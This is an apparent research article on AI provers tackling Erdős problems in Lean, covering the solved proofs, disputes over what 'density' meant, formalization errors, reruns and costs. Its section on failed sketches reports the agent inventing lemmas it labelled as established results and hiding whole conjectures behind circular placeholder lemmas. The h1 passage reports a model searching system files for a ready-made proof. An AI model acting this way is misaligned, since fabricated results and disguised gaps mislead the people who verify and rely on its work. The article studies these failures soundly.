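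The agent did so by starting with all the whole numbers and removing long stretches. For each k, let P = 100ᵏ. The agent removed every number from about 5.5P to 11P + k except 10P. For k = 2, that leaves only the number 100,000 between 55,000 and 110,002.

Any sum from 11P to 11P + k must include a number that is at least 5.5P, and the only such number available is 10P. Whichever half of A lacks 10P therefore has none of these k + 1 sums. At least one of the two halves must lack 10P for infinitely many k, so the gaps in its sumset grow without bound.

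The set is still a basis. A number in the lower part of a removed stretch is the sum of two nearly equal numbers that both lie between that stretch and the previous one. A number near the top of the stretch is the sum of 10P and a much smaller member. Part (ii) does not depend on the meaning of "density", and its wording did not need to change.

### Problem 741, part (i): three versions, two opposite answers

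In part (i), A is a set of whole numbers for which A + A has positive density. Can one always divide A into A₁ and A₂ so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density? In the original Lean statement, "density" meant natural density, and the agent proved that the answer was no with that meaning.

A small change to the construction in part (ii) shows why this version is less interesting than it looks. If we extend each removed stretch to 12P and again keep 10P, A + A still contains almost every number, but every sum from 11P to 12P uses 10P. However we divide A, at least one half lacks 10P for infinitely many P, and for each of those P its sumset contains nothing from 11P to 12P. If that sumset had positive natural density, the proportion of numbers from 11P to 12P that belong to it would have to approach that density as P grows, so no division works.

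In this example, however, if A₁ contains the even members of A and A₂ the odd ones, both sumsets contain a substantial share of the numbers at every large scale. The literal version fails because the share for A₂'s sumset never settles to a limit, a technicality that Burr and Erdős are unlikely to have had in mind. Bloom suggested that Erdős probably meant positive upper density. The statement was changed to match, and the agent proved that the answer to the new version was yes.

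For upper density, each sumset needs to be large only at infinitely many scales, so the sumsets of the two halves can be large at different scales. The agent chose a rapidly growing sequence of limits M₀ < M₁ < M₂ < … and put the members of A between M₀ and M₁ in A₁, those between M₁ and M₂ in A₂, and continued to alternate. Each limit is so much larger than the previous one that the numbers below the previous limit have little effect on the density at the new one.

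If A itself has positive upper density, this is nearly enough. The agent chose limits up to which A contains a fixed share of the numbers. At the end of each of A₁'s turns, A₁ contains almost all members of A up to that limit, and A₂ does the same at the end of each of its turns. The sumset A₁ + A₁ is at least as dense as A₁, because adding one fixed member of A₁ to every member gives a shifted copy of A₁.

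The harder case is when A has density zero but A + A does not. Suppose A₁ has just had its turn, so that every member of A₂ up to N is at most some much smaller number K. Any sum in A + A that is not in A₁ + A₁ must use a member of A₂, and there are at most K + 1 possible values for that member. The number of sums lost is therefore at most

(K + 1) × (the number of members of A up to N)

Since A has density zero, this is a negligible fraction of N once N is large enough compared with K. Almost all the sums up to N must then come from A₁ + A₁. The same argument applies to A₂ at the end of its next turn.

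Taking turns does not work for lower density, where both sumsets must stay large at every scale. Just before A₁'s next turn, all its members so far lie far below N, and so do their sums. Adamczewski and Bloom list the lower-density version as open. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the repository's documentation page, shows "True" in front of that version but credits nobody with a proof.

### How the choice of meaning affects the count

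The table shows the answers to both questions under each meaning.

| Meaning of "positive density" | Does A + B have it in problem 125? | Is the division in problem 741(i) always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | No | No |
| Lower | No | Open |
| Upper | Left open by the agent's proof | Yes |

For problem 125, the agent again first answered the question for natural density, and the statement then changed to lower density, which made the task harder. Showing that the share of integers in the set up to N has no limit as N grows would have been enough to disprove the natural-density version. The new result, that the set has lower density zero, implies the old one because such a set cannot have positive natural density.

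In problem 741(i), the change in wording reversed the answer from no to yes. The reported count of nine uses lower density for problem 125 and upper density for 741(i). Using lower density in both would leave 741(i) open, and using upper density in both would leave 125 open, so either choice would reduce the count to eight, or 2.3% of 353.

There are reasonable grounds for treating the two problems differently. Hasler and Melfi had already studied lower density in problem 125, and Bloom used his knowledge of Erdős's work to judge what 741(i) probably meant. But the choice came after the agent had produced its first proofs, and nobody could ask Erdős what he meant.

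It is easier to find out what a problem means when its author is living. Elsewhere in the project, the agent solved a question from Ben Green's list of open problems, taking the functions in it to be real-valued, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was correct.

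### Checking that the statement is right

Lean cannot check whether a statement expresses what a mathematician meant, so experts on the DeepMind team compared the Lean statement with the original problem after each solution. The paper's list of contributions credits Tsoukalas, Firsching, Bérczi, Suggala and Wagner with validating solutions. Firsching also leads the repository, so this check was not fully independent. The team then posted its results in the discussion threads on Bloom's site, where other mathematicians could object.

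Problem 124 had shown in November 2025 why this mattered. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported Aristotle's proof on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone familiar with the problem should first confirm the statement. Bloom answered that the statement matched one of the published versions, which had turned out to be very easy. The repository now has a separate statement for the version that leaves out the smallest powers. Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty when they went through the catalogue. Many entries are flawed when read literally, so an expert has to judge whether a formal proof answers the intended question.

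Most misformalizations are plainer mistakes than the ones about density. *Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 corrected cases by where the fault lay:

| Source of the fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| The original was clear, but the Lean translation was wrong | 252 |
| The original left out a condition that experts would assume | 23 |
| The original text itself was wrong | 16 |

One translation error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean definition required every coefficient to be odd, including those beyond the polynomial's degree. Those coefficients are all zero, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. The two density questions fit best in the middle row, since mathematicians often write "density" and leave readers to infer which kind.

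The maintainers use several checks to find such errors. They add small test theorems about new definitions, such as a proof that the even numbers have density 1/2. For the OEIS run, the agent had to prove that each definition gave the right first few terms. These tests would not have caught the problem with 741(i), because the definition of natural density was correct and the question was whether Erdős had meant natural density. The maintainers also inspect the proofs and disproofs from AlphaProof's regular runs, which is closer to how the density problem was found.

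A system that tries every statement is more likely to solve those that were accidentally made too easy, so its successes need closer checking than its failures. Formalization errors can also make a statement too hard or impossible to prove. The *Formal Conjectures* paper describes an audit of 100 statements that found at least 14 unfaithful to their source. Of these, seven were still valid problems and no easier than intended, three were weaker than intended, and four were impossible to prove. The audit covered mostly solved problems and tests, so it cannot give an error rate for the 353 open statements. Many of the 353 were also yes-or-no questions, which the agent could solve even if the statement was false, by proving that the answer is no. Misformalization therefore probably explains few of the 344 failures, although nobody has published an audit of them.

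## Problems 26, 138, 152 and 846: variants and short constructions

The wording of the other four solved statements raises no such doubts. Their proofs are short and elementary. They differ mainly in how much of the original question each one answers and how much of the answer already existed.

### Problem 138: a side question about van der Waerden numbers

If the numbers from 1 to 8 are coloured red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue, no three evenly spaced numbers have the same colour. With the numbers from 1 to 9, every colouring in two colours contains three evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to N contains k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, so W(3) = 9. The next two values are W(4) = 35 and W(5) = 178.

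For large k, mathematicians know very little about the size of W(k). primereboot's January 2026 copy of Bloom's entry gives the best general lower bound as a constant times 2ᵏ, which Kozik and Shabanov proved. The upper bound, proved by Timothy Gowers, is a tower of five 2s with k + 9 at the top. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof that W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, meaning that W(k) eventually outgrows Cᵏ for every constant C. In 1981 he also asked whether the ratio W(k+1)/W(k) and the difference W(k+1) − W(k) each tend to infinity.

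The agent settled the question about the difference by proving that W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k. The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 in which no k evenly spaced numbers share a colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, now avoiding only k + 1 evenly spaced numbers of one colour. It colours each new number red if that doesn't create k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers, and blue otherwise.

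Suppose this greedy method gets stuck at a number x. Then x comes next after k evenly spaced red numbers, a distance r apart, and also after k evenly spaced blue numbers, a distance b apart. The original colouring contains no such progression, so each of these two must include an added number. This forces r and b to be less than k. Since b is less than k, the red progression x − r, x − 2r, ..., x − kr includes x − br. Likewise, the blue progression includes x − rb, which is the same number. No number can be both red and blue, so the method never gets stuck.

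The argument would work for one more number but not beyond that, because r can then be larger than k, and x − rb may lie beyond the end of the blue progression. Each step from k to k + 1 therefore adds only about k numbers to the colouring. Summing these gives a lower bound of about k²/2 for W(k), and the kth root of this bound tends to 1. Answering the main question would require the colouring's length to be multiplied, at a typical step, by a factor that grows without limit. Starting from W(4) = 35, the agent's inequality gives only W(5) ≥ 39, while the actual value is 178.

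The bound of k²/2 is much weaker than the known bound of 2ᵏ, but the known bound did not answer the question about differences. A sequence can double at most steps and still grow by only 1 at infinitely many others. The agent proved that W(k) does not behave this way, but it did not improve the known bounds on its size.

Google DeepMind's repository page *Erdős Problem 138* lists separate statements for the main question, the ratio, the difference and W(k)/2ᵏ. If all four were there at the time of the run, problem 138 contributed one success and three failures to the count. Bloom pointed out that the proof also works when the two colours have different target lengths, as Tsoukalas and colleagues report, and asked what the method could show for more than two colours.

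### Problem 26: refuting a weaker claim

Problem 26 is about which numbers have a divisor in a given set A. One in every a numbers is divisible by a, so the share of numbers with a divisor in A is at most the sum of 1/a over all a in A. Harold Davenport and Erdős proved in 1951 that this share can reach 100% only if the sum is infinite.

The question, from 1995, is about adding the same whole number k ≥ 1 to every member of A. If the reciprocals of A have an infinite sum, must there be a k for which almost all whole numbers (a set of density 1) have a divisor of the form a + k, with a in A? Erdős's own version left out the condition on the sum, so the 1951 theorem already gave the answer no, because any set whose reciprocals have a finite sum is a counterexample. primereboot's copy of Bloom's entry calls it strange that he asked the question more than 40 years after that theorem.

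The version with an infinite sum also had an answer before the agent's proof. Imre Ruzsa had found a counterexample with a finite sum, and van Doorn explained in the comments on Bloom's site how to change it so that the sum is infinite. By January 2026, only a variant from Tenenbaum was still open. He asked whether, for every ε > 0, there is a shift k for which at least a share 1 − ε of the whole numbers have a divisor of the form a + k.

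Refuting Tenenbaum's weaker claim also refutes the original, because a shift that covers almost all numbers also covers at least 99% of them, and at least 99.9%. Refuting the original does not necessarily refute Tenenbaum's claim. If shift k of some set covered a share of exactly 1 − 1/k, no shift would cover almost all numbers, so the set would refute the original claim. It would not refute Tenenbaum's, because the shares would still come arbitrarily close to 100%.

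The agent's set refutes both, because no shift of it covers more than about 33.5% of the whole numbers. As in problem 12, the agent built the set in blocks using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be the primes from 29 upwards. It chose each member a of a block so that a + 1 is a multiple of q₁, a + 2 a multiple of q₂, and so on up to a limit that grows from block to block. The reciprocals of each block's members add up to between 0.1 and 0.2, so the sum over all blocks is infinite.

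Now fix a shift k. The shifted set has three parts:

- In every block whose limit is at least k, all the shifted members are multiples of q_k. Any number with a divisor among them is also a multiple of q_k, so these blocks together cover at most 1/29 of the whole numbers, even though their reciprocals have an infinite sum.
- The last block before those covers at most 0.2, because shifting its members upwards only makes their reciprocals smaller.
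- The limit for each block is ten times the number of members in all earlier blocks. The blocks that remain therefore have at most k/10 members between them. After the shift each of these is larger than k, so together they cover less than 0.1.

The total is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 1/29, or about 0.334. Ruzsa's counterexample also relies on giving the far end of the shifted set a common prime factor. The agent added control over the size of the blocks, so that a single bound holds for every shift.

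### Problem 152: isolated sums

In a Sidon set, no two different pairs of members have the same sum. For example, {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set with ten sums, including each number added to itself: 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. The sums 12 and 14 are isolated, meaning that no other sum is one more or one less than either of them. Problem 152, from 1994, asks whether the number of isolated sums must grow without limit as Sidon sets get larger.

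The agent proved that a Sidon set with n members has at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 isolated sums, so the number of isolated sums must grow without limit as n does. The bound guarantees none for sets of up to 100 members. For a set of 1,000 members, it guarantees 56,249 out of 500,500 sums, and for very large sets about one sum in eight. There are only about n²/2 sums in total, so no lower bound could grow faster than a constant multiple of n².

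The proof compares the sums with the differences between members. There are about n²/2 sums and about n² differences, counting negative ones. If two sums are 1 apart, so that a + b + 1 = c + d, then (a − c) + 1 = d − b, so two differences are also 1 apart. Swapping a with b, c with d, or both gives more such differences, so each pair of sums 1 apart gives four pairs of differences 1 apart, apart from a small number of exceptions. The same holds for sums 2 or 3 apart.

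This limits how many sums can be neighbours. There can be at most about n² pairs of neighbouring differences, one for each difference, so there can be at most about n²/4 pairs of neighbouring sums, which is half the number of sums. If almost no sum is isolated, nearly all the sums must therefore come in separate pairs, such as 10 and 11, with gaps on both sides.

The agent still had to rule out this arrangement. It would reach the maximum of n² neighbouring differences, so nearly every difference would be followed by another, forming long unbroken runs. In such runs, about n² pairs of differences are 2 apart and about n² are 3 apart. Dividing by four gives about n²/4 pairs of sums at each distance. But when sums come in separate pairs, each two sums with a gap of 2 give two pairs that are 3 apart. For example, if 11 and 13 are sums and 12 is not, then 10 and 14 must also be sums, so 10 and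 13 are 3 apart, as are 11 and 14. There should therefore be at least twice as many pairs at distance 3 as at distance 2, which contradicts the equal counts.

The agent's written proof replaces each "nearly" with an exact inequality and tracks the errors, which produce the term 100n. It uses no theorem about Sidon sets beyond the basic counts of sums and differences. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention no earlier partial results on this problem.

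### Problem 846: edges as points

Suppose an infinite set of points in the plane can be split into m parts, none of which has three points on a line. Then any n points of the set include at least n/m from a single part, and no three of those are on a line. In 1992, Erdős, Nešetřil and Rödl asked whether, conversely, the set can always be split into finitely many such parts if there is a fixed ε > 0 such that any n of its points include at least εn with no three on a line. primereboot's *Problem #846* listed no progress in January 2026.

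The agent's answer is no. It took an infinite list of numbers, thought of as the vertices of a network, and joined every pair by an edge. It then turned the edge between a and b into the point

(a + b, a² + ab + b²)

Three edges that form a triangle with corners a, b and c become three points on the line y = (a + b + c)x − (ab + bc + ca). If the corners are 0, 1 and 3, for instance, the points are (1, 1), (3, 9) and (4, 13), which all lie on y = 4x − 3. The agent used numbers that grow extremely fast, with 100 to the power 4ⁿ as the nth, so no other three points lie on a line.

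Two standard facts about networks complete the proof. The first is that the vertices of any network can be divided into two groups so that at least half of the edges run between the groups. Those edges contain no triangle, because two of its three corners would be in the same group. Any n points of the set therefore include at least n/2 with no three on a line, so the condition holds with ε = 1/2. The second, Ramsey's theorem, is that if every edge of an infinite network joining all pairs of vertices gets one of finitely many colours, some triangle has all its edges in one colour. Splitting the points into finitely many parts amounts to colouring the edges, so one part always contains three points on a line.

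An OpenAI model found the same construction at about the same time. Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant (2026) published it in February in *On infinite sets with no 3 on a line*, with the same formula for the points. The only real difference is that they use algebraically independent numbers, which satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, instead of fast-growing ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose 353 statements date from early February, describe the two discoveries as independent.

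The result also follows from a theorem more than two years older, as Rödl pointed out when Putterman and his co-authors showed him their proof. In *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales-Jewett cubes*, Reiher, Rödl and Sales (2023) studied strings of the symbols 1, 2 and 3. A combinatorial line is a set of three strings, such as 111, 121 and 131, that agree in some positions and run through 1, 2 and 3 together in the others. For any number of colours r, they constructed a set of strings in which every colouring with r colours gives some combinatorial line a single colour. Yet from any selection of strings in this set, one can keep a share as close to two-thirds as one likes without keeping all three strings of any line.

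Each string gives the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and the strings in each relevant triple give three points on a straight line. Projecting the points onto the plane in a typical direction keeps these triples on lines and puts no other triples on a line. Combining one such set for each r answers problem 846 with a better constant than the AI systems found, since ε can be anything below 2/3 instead of 1/2.

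The theorem does not mention points in the plane, which may explain why nobody had connected it to the problem. But Reiher and colleagues also answered a related question, problem 847, which replaces three points on a line with progressions of three numbers. They state in their abstract that they answer a question of Erdős, Nešetřil and Rödl, yet primereboot's *Problem #847* still listed no progress in January 2026, so the catalogue was behind the literature on both problems.

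The new proof is still useful because it is much simpler. Putterman and colleagues note that it also gives a better bound for finite sets. It produces sets of k points that satisfy the condition but need at least on the order of log k / log log k parts. About log k parts are always enough, because each part can take half of the remaining points.

### How the four proofs compare

All four proofs use tools that were available when the questions were posed, between 1981 and 1995. Three use an explicit construction (a rule for extending a colouring, a set made of blocks, and a formula for points), while the proof for Problem 152 uses only counting. None of the proofs needs a new theory or a long chain of earlier results, which suits a prover that has to write every step in Lean. The statements also need little setup. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 846*, for example, uses only a handful of short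 definitions about points on a line.

The answers differ much more in novelty. Adamczewski and Bloom assess the standing of each problem, but not who first answered it. The main question in problem 26 already had an answer, the answer to 846 followed from a published theorem, and the main question in 138 is still open. Problem 152 is the only one of the four where the agent appears to have been the first to answer the whole question listed in the catalogue.

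That does not mean the agent copied the other answers. The 2023 proof related to problem 846 is long and uses a different method, and the known counterexamples for problem 26 were not enough to settle Tenenbaum's variant. Two companies' models arrived at the same formula for 846, which suggests that it is a natural one to try once the problem has been turned into a question about triangles. Both models could also have drawn on similar mathematics in their training data.

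The length of a finished proof is a poor guide to the effort needed to find it. When Tsoukalas and colleagues compared versions of their system on the nine solved statements, the average cost of a proof reached roughly $1,000 for some versions on problem 152, but stayed at about $400 or less on problems 26, 138 and 846. The proof for problem 138 takes only two paragraphs, but the full-featured agent had a clear advantage there, as on problem 125, costing between a fifth and a half as much as the versions without a population of sketches. AlphaProof alone proved none of the nine with about 64 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips for each problem.

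## The 344 unsolved statements: how the attempts failed

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent for up to 3,000 episodes on each of the 353 statements. On 344 of them, it reached that limit without a proof. Each failed search left a population of unfinished sketches, which are the most direct evidence of why it failed.

### What the unfinished sketches contained

The team examined the sketches with the highest Elo ratings for a random sample of the failed problems. The agent had often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the target in a slightly different form, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. For several problems, the best sketches also relied on unproved lemmas that the agent had labelled as established results. The team checked them by hand and found that the agent had made them up.

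The following example of a restated target is invented and does not come from the run. The theorem at the bottom is the twin prime conjecture, which says that p and p + 2 are both prime for infinitely many p.

```
lemma always_another (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p ∈ {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}, N < p := by
  sorry

theorem twin_primes :
    {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}.Infinite :=
  Set.infinite_of_forall_exists_gt always_another
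```

The lemma states that there is such a prime beyond every number N, which restates the conjecture that there are infinitely many. The last line derives the theorem from the lemma with a standard Mathlib result, so Lean compiles the file and reports a single gap, the missing proof of the lemma. The file therefore looks like a nearly finished proof even though the whole conjecture is still unproved.

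The team had tried to prevent this by prompting the model never to cover several reasoning steps with one `sorry`, and by instructing the model that ranked the sketches to treat circular reasoning as a serious flaw. Sketches of this kind still ranked highest. But an Elo rating only compares sketches for the same problem, so the highest-rated one may be the best of a poor set.

A stricter filter can help. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that also runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before the prover adds subgoals to its plan, a language model reviews whether they make the problem easier. With this reviewer, the prover solved one of the hardest problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates within two attempts, while all eight attempts without it failed. In one run without the reviewer, the model unfolded the definitions in a goal to get a lemma that looked new,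 then folded them back and proposed a subgoal identical to the original goal. Every step was valid Lean, so the compiler raised no error, and the model repeated this loop until its budget ran out.

AlphaProof Nexus ranks sketches only after it has produced them, so it may have used much of its budget on loops like this one. But the evidence that the reviewer helps comes from one competition problem that people had already solved. Rejecting a circular lemma also only saves time, and the proof still needs the missing idea.

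An attempt can still succeed after the agent restates the target as a lemma. In the successful episode on problem 125, the agent got past such a lemma by splitting it into three. A restated lemma therefore shows where a search got stuck but not why. The agent could have left the same gap because the problem needed a new idea, because it was trying to prove something false, or because it could not write a sound argument in Lean.

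Tsoukalas and colleagues do not give the size of their sample or count how often each fault occurred. They read only the top-rated sketches, so they could have missed a good idea that the ranking model ranked too low.

Mathematicians who worked with the team on other problems reported that failed attempts improved their understanding, and in one graph theory project, unfinished sketches led to simpler versions of the conjectures. The count of nine excludes such progress. Adamczewski and Bloom point out a similar limitation in their own benchmark, where a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem would score nothing, although mathematicians would often consider it the definitive result on the conjecture.

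### Correct arguments that Lean cannot yet accept

In a journal article, a mathematician can cite a published theorem in one line. In Lean, the theorem has to be in Mathlib, or the prover has to prove it first. For instance, the agent's proof of part (i) of problem 12 needs a bound on the size of the ith odd prime, which it gets from Bertrand's postulate that there is always a prime between n and 2n. Mathlib contains that theorem, so the step takes little work. If the argument had needed a sharper estimate that Mathlib lacked, the agent would have had to prove that estimate itself, and the proof might have been longer than the rest of the file. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that results in Lean may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

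Questions about objects that Mathlib does not define often have no Lean statement, and those without one cannot be among the 344. For other questions, contributors have written the missing definitions. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the repository has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. A new definition usually comes with few proved facts, so the prover has to prove any others it needs.

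In *EUREKA*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a Lean prover on 450 graduate-level statements about random processes. It proved 111 of the 114 statements (97%) that used only objects defined in Mathlib or in the benchmark's shared files, and 243 of the 336 (72%) that assumed properties of objects Mathlib does not define. Ganguly and colleagues think missing definitions explain most of the difference, although the second group may also contain harder mathematics.

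Even with a complete library, writing Lean is a skill of its own. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro correct proofs in ordinary language for 60 olympiad-style problems and asked it to write them in Lean. With 128 tries per problem, none of which it could revise, it solved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, no more than it had without the proofs. When it could revise a single attempt up to 20 times using Lean's error messages, it solved 36.6% of the easier half without the proofs. AlphaProof Nexus gets the same kind of feedback, so difficulty with writing Lean should have affected it less.

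Gaps in Mathlib were probably not the main reason for the 344 failures. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their agents succeed in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization because Mathlib is mature there and problems often split into manageable subgoals. Most of Erdős's problems are in the first two areas. The made-up lemmas also suggest that the library was not the main obstacle. If it had been, many of the missing lemmas should have been real theorems that nobody had yet written in Lean, but in the cases the team describes, the results did not exist anywhere.

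The field of a problem is only a rough guide to whether the method suits it. The agent also settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years, by reformulating it and doing a detailed case analysis of inequalities. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in the harder half of the olympiad set, but only two of the eight in combinatorics. The combinatorics problems need very little theory, so Mathlib's coverage can hardly explain the difference.

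### Famous conjectures in the pool

The failures very probably include the famous main question of problem 138, Erdős's $500 question about how fast the van der Waerden numbers grow. The agent proved a statement that the repository treats as a variant of this question.

It is harder to tell which other well-known conjectures were included. By August 2026, Formal Conjectures had statements for 48 of the 65 hard problems that Bloom chose for the Epoch AI benchmark, including one for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. But the repository grew between February and August, and Adamczewski and Bloom do not say when each statement was added, so it is uncertain whether the Hadwiger–Nelson problem was one of the 344.

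Many of the failures must have been on less prominent questions, so fame can explain only some of them. The 48 problems supplied 50 statements to Bloom's benchmark. Even if the agent had attempted and failed on all 50 in February, they would make up only about one in seven of the failures. The true share of very hard problems could be higher, because Bloom's list leaves out some hard problems, including a few with large prizes.

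### Four versions of the agent on the nine solved statements

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested four versions of their system, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the nine statements it had solved. In the basic agent, several subagents work separately, guided only by Lean's feedback. The other three versions add AlphaProof, a shared population of ranked sketches, or both.

The team ran each version that uses a population ten times per statement, with ten subagents per run. In the versions without a population, the subagents share nothing, so the team ran 100 of them separately and divided them into ten groups of ten. A group counted as a success if any of its members found a proof. The percentages below are read from the paper's charts, and each comes from ten trials with ten subagents each.

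| Statement | Basic | Basic with AlphaProof | Basic with population | Full-featured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
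| Average number solved | 7.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

The basic agent solved all nine problems at least once, but it solved problem 125 in only one group out of ten. The full-featured agent solved that problem in half its runs. On problem 152, the basic agent succeeded eight times in ten and the full-featured agent once in ten. The main run used the full-featured agent, so its success on problem 152 was lucky.

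On average, the basic agent solved more of the nine statements than the full-featured agent did, even though the comparison favours the full-featured agent. Those nine are the ones the full-featured agent had already solved, so they exclude any statement that only the basic agent could prove. Nobody has published a run of the basic agent on all 353.

The costs also depended on the problem. The paper's main chart covers six of the nine statements, and the full-featured agent was cheaper than the versions without a population only on problems 125 and 138. On the other four, it was about half as cost-efficient. Part (ii) of problem 741 was the cheapest of all nine, averaging less than $25 per proof for every version.

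When the team planned the run, it chose the full-featured agent because simpler loops had done poorly on competition problems. It attributes the basic agent's later success partly to better language models and partly to Lean's feedback. The other tests also suggest that the model mattered more than the design. The basic agent proved none of the nine with either smaller model, Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof did not help, and AlphaProof alone also failed on all nine. The runs with smaller models had a limit of 24 hours instead of 48, but the shorter limit is unlikely to explain a drop from nine to zero.

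Kung and colleagues report that LEAP, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, also proved all nine solved problems from their formal statements, without reference proofs or web access. The model seems able to prove these nine in several different systems. The comparison did not include the other 344 statements, so it provides no evidence about them.

### A longer search with a simple loop

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) compared DeepMind's results with those of their own simple loop, also called h1, on six of the nine solved statements: both parts of problem 12 and problems 26, 125, 138 and 152. The loop resembles the basic agent but adds tools for searching Mathlib and regularly stops to summarize its findings for the next stage. They made 16 attempts at each statement with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

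| System | Average solve rate on the six statements |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, one subagent | 36% |
| h1, one attempt | 69% |
| Full-featured agent, one run with ten subagents | 72% |

On problem 125, all 16 attempts with h1 failed because Lean timed out and the software could not recover. Excluding that problem, h1 solved 82.5% at an average cost of $121 per success, while the full-featured agent solved 76% at $317. The $317 excludes the cost of running AlphaProof, which Tsoukalas and colleagues put at about $60 per problem.

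This comparison shows that an attempt can fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics, since a software timeout counts the same as a failure to find a workable idea. It also shows that the wording of the prompt matters. One h1 attempt with detailed instructions did better than six with one-line instructions, under the same $150 limit per attempt. The detailed instructions told the model not to give up just because a problem was open. They also warned that the library contained no finished proof under a guessable name, after Moalla and colleagues had seen the model searching the computer's files. DeepMind's prompts also encouraged persistence, so better wording might not have prevented many of its failures.

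Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 open statements from across Formal Conjectures and settled eight. One of the eight, a variant of problem 138 about whether W(k)/2ᵏ tends to infinity, may well have been among the 344.

### How many solvable statements the run missed by chance

The reruns make it possible to estimate how many of the 344 failures were bad luck. Suppose there are ten statements that the agent solves in one run out of ten. A single run will solve about one of them and miss the other nine. A success on such a statement therefore suggests that there were about nine similar ones that the agent missed. In general, if the agent solves a statement with probability p in each run, its success suggests

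(1 − p) / p

similar statements missed. The table applies this to the full-featured agent's rerun rates.

| Solved statement | Solve rate in reruns | Similar statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 10% | 9 |
| 125 | 50% | 1 |
| 12(i) | 80% | 0.25 |
| 12(ii) and 741(i) | 90% each | 0.11 each |
| 26, 138, 741(ii) and 846 | 100% each | 0 |

These kinds total about 10.5 statements. If the agent had proved them all, it would have solved about 19 or 20 of the 353, or 5.5%.

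Almost all of that estimate comes from problem 152, which the agent solved in one rerun out of ten. The Wilson interval for one success in ten trials runs from about 1.8% to 40%. Problem 152 would account for about 55 missed statements at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher, so the total could be anywhere from about 3 to 56, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other rates.

A second run should again solve about nine statements. The rerun rates for the original nine add up to 7.2, so it should solve about 7.2 of them and miss 1.8. It should also solve about 1.8 new ones, because a statement with probability p of being solved in each run has the same chance, p(1 − p), of being solved only in the first run as only in the second. Together, the two runs should solve about eleven.

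That 1.8 is also an estimate of the variance of the count, so the count would typically vary by about 1.3 between runs, compared with about three if every statement had the same chance of being solved.

These calculations assume that the reruns had the same chance of success as the main run, but the reruns stopped after 48 hours and the main run after 3,000 episodes. The variance calculation also assumes that success on one statement is independent of success on another, which is doubtful for the two parts of problem 12.

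The estimate of missed statements also gives no information about those the agent had almost no chance of solving. Suppose 300 of the 344 each had a 0.1% chance of being solved in one run. The expected number of successes among them would be 0.3, so most runs would solve none, just as if all 300 were impossible for the agent. With a much larger budget, the agent might solve some of them. But under the central estimate, repeating the run a few times would leave more than 330 of the 344 unsolved.

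### What the failures cost

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of the nine successes at "a few hundred dollars per problem". That figure covers only model use in searches that ended in a proof. The averages in the later comparison of the four agents also exclude any run or group that found nothing. The team acknowledges that these figures leave out much of the cost of discovery, because it had to search all 353 statements to find the few the agent could solve.

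Leaving failed attempts out of the average cost makes little difference when most attempts succeed. For h1 on the five statements it could solve, the average is $121 for successful attempts and $138 for all attempts. But in DeepMind's main run, there were about 38 failures for every success. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per statement solved.

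The $300 figure is an illustration, and it is probably too low for the failures, because a successful search stops as soon as it finds a proof, while a failed one continues to the limit. Ganguly and colleagues tested 2,012 entries from eight benchmarks. The 116 unsolved entries were 6% of the total but accounted for 27% of the cost, or about six times as much per entry, on average, as the solved ones.

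## An earlier sweep of 700 open problems, and the part played by obscurity

In December 2025, another team led by Google DeepMind tried almost every open problem in Bloom's catalogue. Its system, Aletheia, wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so nobody had to state the problems in Lean first. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports correct answers to 13 of 700 problems. Four appeared to be new, and the other nine were already in the literature.

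### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model made for long reasoning. It drafts a proof, checks it and revises it. The team could not have read 700 attempted proofs, so it used the automatic check to decide which ones people should look at.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed the automatic check | 212 |
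| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers that appeared to be new | 4 |

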